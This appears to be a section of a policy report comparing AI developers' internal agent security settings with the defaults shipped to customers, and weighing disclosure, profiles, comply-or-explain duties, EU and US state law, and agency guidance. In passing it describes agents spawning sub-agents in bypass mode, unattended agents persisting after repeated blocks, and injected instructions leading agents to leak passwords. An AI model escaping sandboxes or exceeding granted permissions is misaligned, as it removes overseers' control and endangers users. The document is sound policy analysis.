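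The cybersecurity tests are more complicated, because the systems that Anthropic's models attacked belonged to other organisations. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computer but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop it being used to attack someone else's. Checking that a test environment is isolated presents a similar problem, since the tester does the work and outsiders get much of the protection. But the failure also hurt Anthropic, through halted evaluations, months of investigation and public criticism. Anthropic already had strong reasons to check that the tests were isolated, but it relied on a partner's configuration.

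## Whether disclosure or standards should close the gaps

Companies leave safeguards off partly because customers can't see what they are missing, and partly because someone else bears most of the loss. Publishing internal settings would help customers see how they differ from the shipped defaults. A legal minimum for defaults would take some of the choice away from the company. As intermediate remedies, companies could ship their internal settings as a ready-made profile, or they could be required to match those settings in their defaults or explain why they don't.

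| Remedy | Who would check it | Main cost | Gaps it would close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish internal settings | Anyone can compare the documents, but only someone with inside access can confirm them | Writing and regular updates | None directly |
| Ship them as a profile | Anyone who installs the product | Replacing company-specific values and supporting users | Codex's gaps in automatic review and login storage, for users who choose the profile |
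| Match or explain | An auditor for the facts, customers for the reasons | An entry for each setting and plan | Gaps with no good reason behind them |
| Minimum standard | A regulator | Testing, paperwork and some lost convenience | Sandboxes that start switched off or fail without stopping the agent |

### Publishing internal settings

OpenAI's published configuration shows how much a company can disclose in one short article. If Anthropic likewise published the rules for its engineers' laptops, customers would learn whether staff must use Claude Code's sandbox, and therefore whether there is a gap between those rules and the public default.

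However, a company may not have a single internal setting to publish. OpenAI sends rules to staff machines through several channels, partly to test different configurations by team, user group or environment. The published extracts don't show how many engineers work under those exact values. A better disclosure would give the share of staff under each configuration.

Published settings also record only what the company believes is in force. Anthropic could not have disclosed that its contractors lacked biological filters, because it didn't know. It would be more useful for companies to publish measured coverage, such as the percentage of last month's staff sessions that ran in a sandbox. They would still need to define carefully which agents count, as the different estimates of OpenAI's monitoring coverage show.

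Most individual users will never read what a company discloses, but the security staff of large customers, journalists and competitors will. Disclosure would therefore work mainly by putting pressure on the company, and that pressure could take years to change a default that individuals rely on.

### A ready-made profile

Codex already lets users save settings as named profiles, so OpenAI could include one that reproduces its staff configuration. The profile would turn on Auto-review and the keyring. It would also turn on network access and the address filter together, so nobody could open the network and forget the filter.

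OpenAI couldn't copy its own file unchanged for users, because a freelancer, for example, has no use for OpenAI's workspace ID or its list of permitted addresses. During set-up, Codex would have to ask which addresses the project needs and whether the user has anywhere to send logs. If the user had no answer, the list would stay empty and log export would stay off.

After each release, outsiders could install Codex and compare its profile with OpenAI's latest published settings. They still couldn't tell whether OpenAI's engineers had started using stricter ones.

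In October 2025, Anthropic released the software behind Claude Code's sandbox as an open-source preview. Developers can use it to confine other agents and programs without setting up a container, but they still have to choose the limits, which a profile would supply.

A profile affects only users who choose it, and many never change a setting. It also can't provide a security team or stop people from switching it off. It would be most useful to small firms, which often have someone who could choose sensible settings but lacks the time to work them out.

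### Match or explain

Under this remedy, a company would either give customers the same setting as its staff or publish its reason for the difference. Britain's corporate governance code similarly requires listed companies to comply with its provisions or explain why they haven't. A company should have to explain the difference whether its staff work with more safeguards than customers or fewer.

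The following entry covers log export in Codex. The current settings are real, but the explanation and commitments are invented.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Internal practice | On, including the text of prompts (8 May 2026) |
| Share of staff sessions covered | OpenAI to supply the figure |
| Default for a new individual user | Off (June 2026) |
| Match or explain | Explain |
| Reason | Most individuals have nobody to read exported logs, and a second copy of their prompts could expose private material. |
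| What individuals have instead | Session transcripts saved on their own machine |
| Business customers | The reason does not apply to firms with security staff. From the next release, set-up will ask administrators whether to export logs, where to send them and whether to include prompts. |
| How to match the internal setting | Add the export settings to `config.toml` and choose a destination |
| Next review | In 90 days, or sooner if either setting changes |

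The entry would leave the gap open for individuals. For businesses, having to explain the default for each type of customer might lead the developer to change it, or at least to add a question during set-up.

An entry for login storage would be harder to write. OpenAI could point out that some servers have no keyring. That is a reason not to require one everywhere, but it doesn't justify leaving the choice to someone with an ordinary laptop. A company that would have to publish such a weak excuse may find it easier to fix the setting.

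The duty could also expose forgotten exemptions. Someone at Anthropic would have had to justify the contractors' missing filters, and would probably have struggled to do so. This works only if the company looks for exemptions before it fills in the form, so an auditor should test a sample of real traffic as well as read the entries.

How much work a disclosure duty creates depends on how many settings it covers. Defaults change so often that an annual report would soon be out of date. A large developer could manage a list of about ten important settings, updated alongside the product's release notes. The duty should probably exempt very small developers, because at a start-up with five employees, "internal practice" may just be the settings on the founder's laptop.

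Large customers, such as hospitals and government departments, could ask for these entries before signing a contract, without waiting for a law. The seller could then publish them for everyone.

### A minimum standard for defaults

A minimum standard could require any agent that runs commands on a customer's computer to start in a working sandbox, and to stop if the sandbox fails to load. Codex already meets most of this standard. Anthropic would have to turn on Claude Code's sandbox by default and prevent the agent from continuing without it when a component is missing.

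The standard should specify what the agent must be unable to do and leave the method to the company. A regulator writing rules in early 2025 might well have required human approval for every command. Anthropic's later experiment suggests that this would have locked in a worse safeguard than automatic review. A rule that malicious instructions in a project must not be able to make the agent send the user's passwords to a stranger would have stayed useful much longer.

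Google offers a precedent for making a safeguard the default. In 2021, it began turning on two-step verification, which requires a second proof of identity at login, for people who had not chosen it. By February 2022, Google had enrolled more than 150 million people and reported a 50% fall in compromised accounts among them. It published no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed, but the size of the fall is encouraging.

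Google started with accounts that already had a backup method, such as a recovery phone number, which reduced the risk of locking people out. A sandbox standard could likewise start on the platforms where sandboxes cause the least trouble. It could also let users exempt one tool, such as Docker, without turning off the sandbox for everything else.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union already has a general rule about defaults. The Cyber Resilience Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), requires manufacturers to sell connected hardware and software "with a secure by default configuration". Its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting.

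The Act requires each manufacturer to assess the risks of its own product, based on its intended purpose and expected use, instead of listing the settings that count as secure. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) gives the example of a microcontroller, a small chip that controls devices. Its maker may have to ship it with its network connections off, and a company that builds the chip into another product can then turn them on. Codex similarly blocks network access for commands by default.

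Manufacturers can agree on a less secure configuration with a business customer only if the product is tailored to that customer. Commission staff explain in the FAQs that minor customisation of a product sold to many businesses doesn't qualify. An ordinary Enterprise plan for a coding agent presumably wouldn't qualify either.

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July guidance, adds that a company may not judge the risks by its own costs, commercial strategy or tolerance for risk. This is the part of the Act most relevant to the cost model, because a company that bears a tenth of a customer's loss would still have to provide security appropriate to the whole risk.

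#### Which agents it covers

The Act covers software that people install. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says this includes phone apps and browser extensions, but generally not web applications used only through a browser. Claude Code and Claude in Chrome therefore appear to be covered. Codex appears to be covered too, even though its command-line program is open source, because under the guidance, free software can count as commercial when its maker uses it to sell other services.

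It is less clear whether the Act covers personal agents that run in the cloud. It does cover remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the installed product needs for one of its functions. A dot may meet this test when someone uses it through the ChatGPT desktop app but not when they use it in a browser, so the freelancer in the malicious-email example could lose the Act's protection by switching from the app to a browser.

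If an update, such as a change to a default, raises a product's cybersecurity risk in a way the original assessment didn't foresee, the manufacturer may have to assess the product again as if it were new. Replacing human approval with automatic review could raise the risk in this way, although a company that could show automatic review was safer would have a good argument that it didn't.

#### What it would mean for the gaps

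Without a more specific standard, it is unclear whether Claude Code's current default would satisfy the Act. Anthropic could argue that auto mode deals with the risks well enough without a sandbox. A regulator could reply that Anthropic itself described auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox and not a substitute for one.

CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the three European standards bodies, accepted a request to write more specific standards, around 41 in all. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, the deadlines run from the end of October 2026 to the end of October 2027. Companies don't have to use these standards, but those that follow one the EU has officially cited are presumed to comply with the CRA. A standard that explicitly covered agents could turn a vague duty into a sandbox requirement.

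The Act also requires products to record relevant internal activity, with a way for users to opt out. The transcripts that Codex and Claude Code save locally may meet this requirement, so it wouldn't necessarily change the default for log export. The Act doesn't require anyone to read the records either, so it leaves most of the monitoring gap open.

Enforcement is likely to start with the company's own assessment. The Act lists products that need stricter checks, such as browsers and password managers, but coding agents aren't on the list. National authorities can demand the documents they need to assess a product, including internal ones, and consumer groups will be able to bring collective actions from December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* says the July guidance is not binding, so courts may read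 the Act differently.

The Act regulates products on the market and doesn't require a company to compare them with the tools its staff use. Its duty on defaults wouldn't cover the deletion of Anthropic's computing jobs, for example.

### State laws on catastrophic risk

American state laws cover more of what companies do internally, but for a different purpose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. The large ones must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, these summaries are due every three months or at another reasonable interval.

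Customers won't see these summaries, because companies submit them through a confidential channel and they are exempt from California's public-records law, according to the bill's digest on Plural Policy, a site that tracks legislation. The published framework must also cover internal use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but companies can redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

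The threshold for catastrophe is also far above the harms that most users face. An analysis for the California State Assembly, written before the bill passed, defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage above $1 billion. A freelancer's stolen contracts or an engineer's leaked cloud credentials would not normally come close to either threshold. The law fits the contractors' missing biological filters better, because those filters exist to prevent mass casualties.

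New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports from large frontier developers. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. An auditor checking a company's plans for catastrophic risk would have little reason to ask whether its coding agent runs in a sandbox by default on users' computers.

| Rule | Main concern | Sets security requirements for shipped defaults? | Covers internal use? |
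|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Security of products and their users | Yes, from December 2027 | No, apart from systems the product needs |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Severe harm from frontier models | No | Only as part of managing severe risks |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers' safety practices, with audits | No | Only as part of managing severe risks |

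Together, these laws cover both how developers secure their own agents and the defaults they ship to users, but none requires a company to publish the two side by side. The audits in Illinois could still help find looser internal settings. An auditor who tested whether biological filters ran on all of a developer's traffic, rather than just reading the policy, could have found Anthropic's failure much sooner.

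### Official guidance on agents

Security agencies have been more specific than legislators about agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance with the American agencies CISA and NSA and their counterparts in Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

The agencies want agents to fail safely by default, stopping and referring the problem to a person when a situation is uncertain. They also recommend logging by default, a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before they run, and isolation that prevents an agent from editing its own logs. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or hand work to other agents without approval and a time limit.

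Some current products fall short of this advice. Claude Code and Codex can both continue when a protection fails to load, and an unattended Claude Code agent can carry on after repeated blocks without anyone asking why it keeps trying.

The advice on delegation would also have helped at Anthropic, where old instructions led an agent to start sub-agents in bypass mode. Requiring approval for delegation and making permissions expire would have addressed both the excessive access and how long it lasted.

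But the agencies wrote mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with selling people an agent that reads all their email. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour and ways to halt an agent. A family can use a stop button but is unlikely to monitor an agent live.

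The US standards agency NIST has started work on standards for AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reported in February that the programme would address security, identity and how agents work together. NIST's AI centre also asked the public for evidence on securing agents. The law firm Pillsbury expects the work may lead to guidance that influences what companies buy. NIST could help buyers compare defaults by defining a few common tests, so that "sandbox on" would mean the same thing in two products.

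### What outside evaluators could check

A researcher can check a shipped default without special access by creating a new account, installing the agent and seeing what it does. Internal practice is much harder to check, but the developers' 2026 agreements with METR show that it is possible.

METR's pilot at OpenAI looked at the company's internal monitoring, and METR's agreement with Anthropic covers the four cybersecurity incidents. Neither arrangement's stated scope includes the security settings that customers get.

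An evaluator that already has access could, with little extra work, sample staff machines, record ten settings and compare them with the public defaults. Its agreement with the company should let it publish the results without the company's approval, except for narrow redactions. Anthropic didn't use its veto over METR's review of its Risk Report, but a company with an embarrassing result might use one.

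Someone would have to pay for this, and METR's staff may reasonably consider catastrophic risks a better use of their time. An ordinary security auditor could do most of the comparison, because it involves reading configurations and testing whether they work. It doesn't require expertise in how an AI model might scheme.

### Objections

#### Disclosure could help attackers

An exact list of the addresses an agent can contact shows an attacker where to look for a way to send out stolen data. A list of unmonitored clusters would be even more useful to them. Companies should keep such details private, at least until they have fixed the weaknesses.

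Most of a useful comparison doesn't depend on sensitive details. OpenAI replaced its workspace ID with a placeholder in the published extract, and readers lost nothing of value. It named one blocked site, pastebin.com, but an attacker who switches to an unfamiliar site still needs approval. A customer can copy the policy knowing only that unknown addresses need approval. For details that are sensitive, an evaluator could confirm the setting and publish only whether it matches.

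#### The same settings could suit nobody

Staff and new users need different network settings, so requiring identical ones would make at least one group less safe or less productive. Differences like this are a strong argument against simply requiring companies to give both groups the same settings, and the main reason to let companies explain the differences instead. They are a weaker argument against a minimum standard, because a company could still give either group more protection than the minimum.

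#### Strict defaults could push people into bypass mode

Anthropic's experience makes this a serious worry. When approval prompts were the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode.

The invented numbers in the earlier cost model give a rough idea of how bad the reaction would have to be. There, the yearly chance of harm was 4% with automatic review, 1% with a sandbox as well, and 10% with neither. Suppose a company turns the sandbox on by default and a share x of users responds by switching off all protection. The average chance of harm becomes:

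1% × (1 − x) + 10% × x

This equals the original 4% when x is one-third, so the stricter default is safer overall if fewer than a third of users give up on protection and less safe if more do.

The real threshold could be quite different. The quarter of sessions in bypass mode doesn't predict how many users would turn off a sandbox, because those users were avoiding constant prompts, whereas a sandbox reduces prompts but breaks some tools. OpenAI could provide much better evidence by publishing how many Codex users choose full access, since Codex starts in a sandbox. Companies can also reduce the harm from users' reactions. When a tool fails, the agent should offer an exception for that tool before the user looks for a way to turn off all protections.

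#### Companies could weaken or hide their internal practice

If a company must match the customer's setting to its own, it can comply by improving the customer's setting or weakening its own. Weakening its own would usually be foolish, because the company bears the full loss on its own systems. Requiring the company to publish any loosening of staff settings would further discourage weakening them.

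The bigger danger is that companies will hide their internal practices, because doing so is easy. A company could call a strict rule a "recommendation" and leave it out of the comparison, or describe its practice too broadly for anyone to check. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic's statement that its most autonomous internal agents have sandboxing or auto-mode classifiers is accurate, but they can't tell from it how many have both. The disclosure duty should therefore cover what runs on staff machines, whatever the company calls it, and an auditor should sample those machines.

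Voluntary disclosure also penalises the companies that disclose. OpenAI published its staff settings, which let outsiders criticise how they differ from the defaults users get. Anthropic described its failures in detail and received complaints from a member of Congress, while competitors that published nothing comparable avoided the same scrutiny. Requiring all large developers to disclose would remove much of that penalty.
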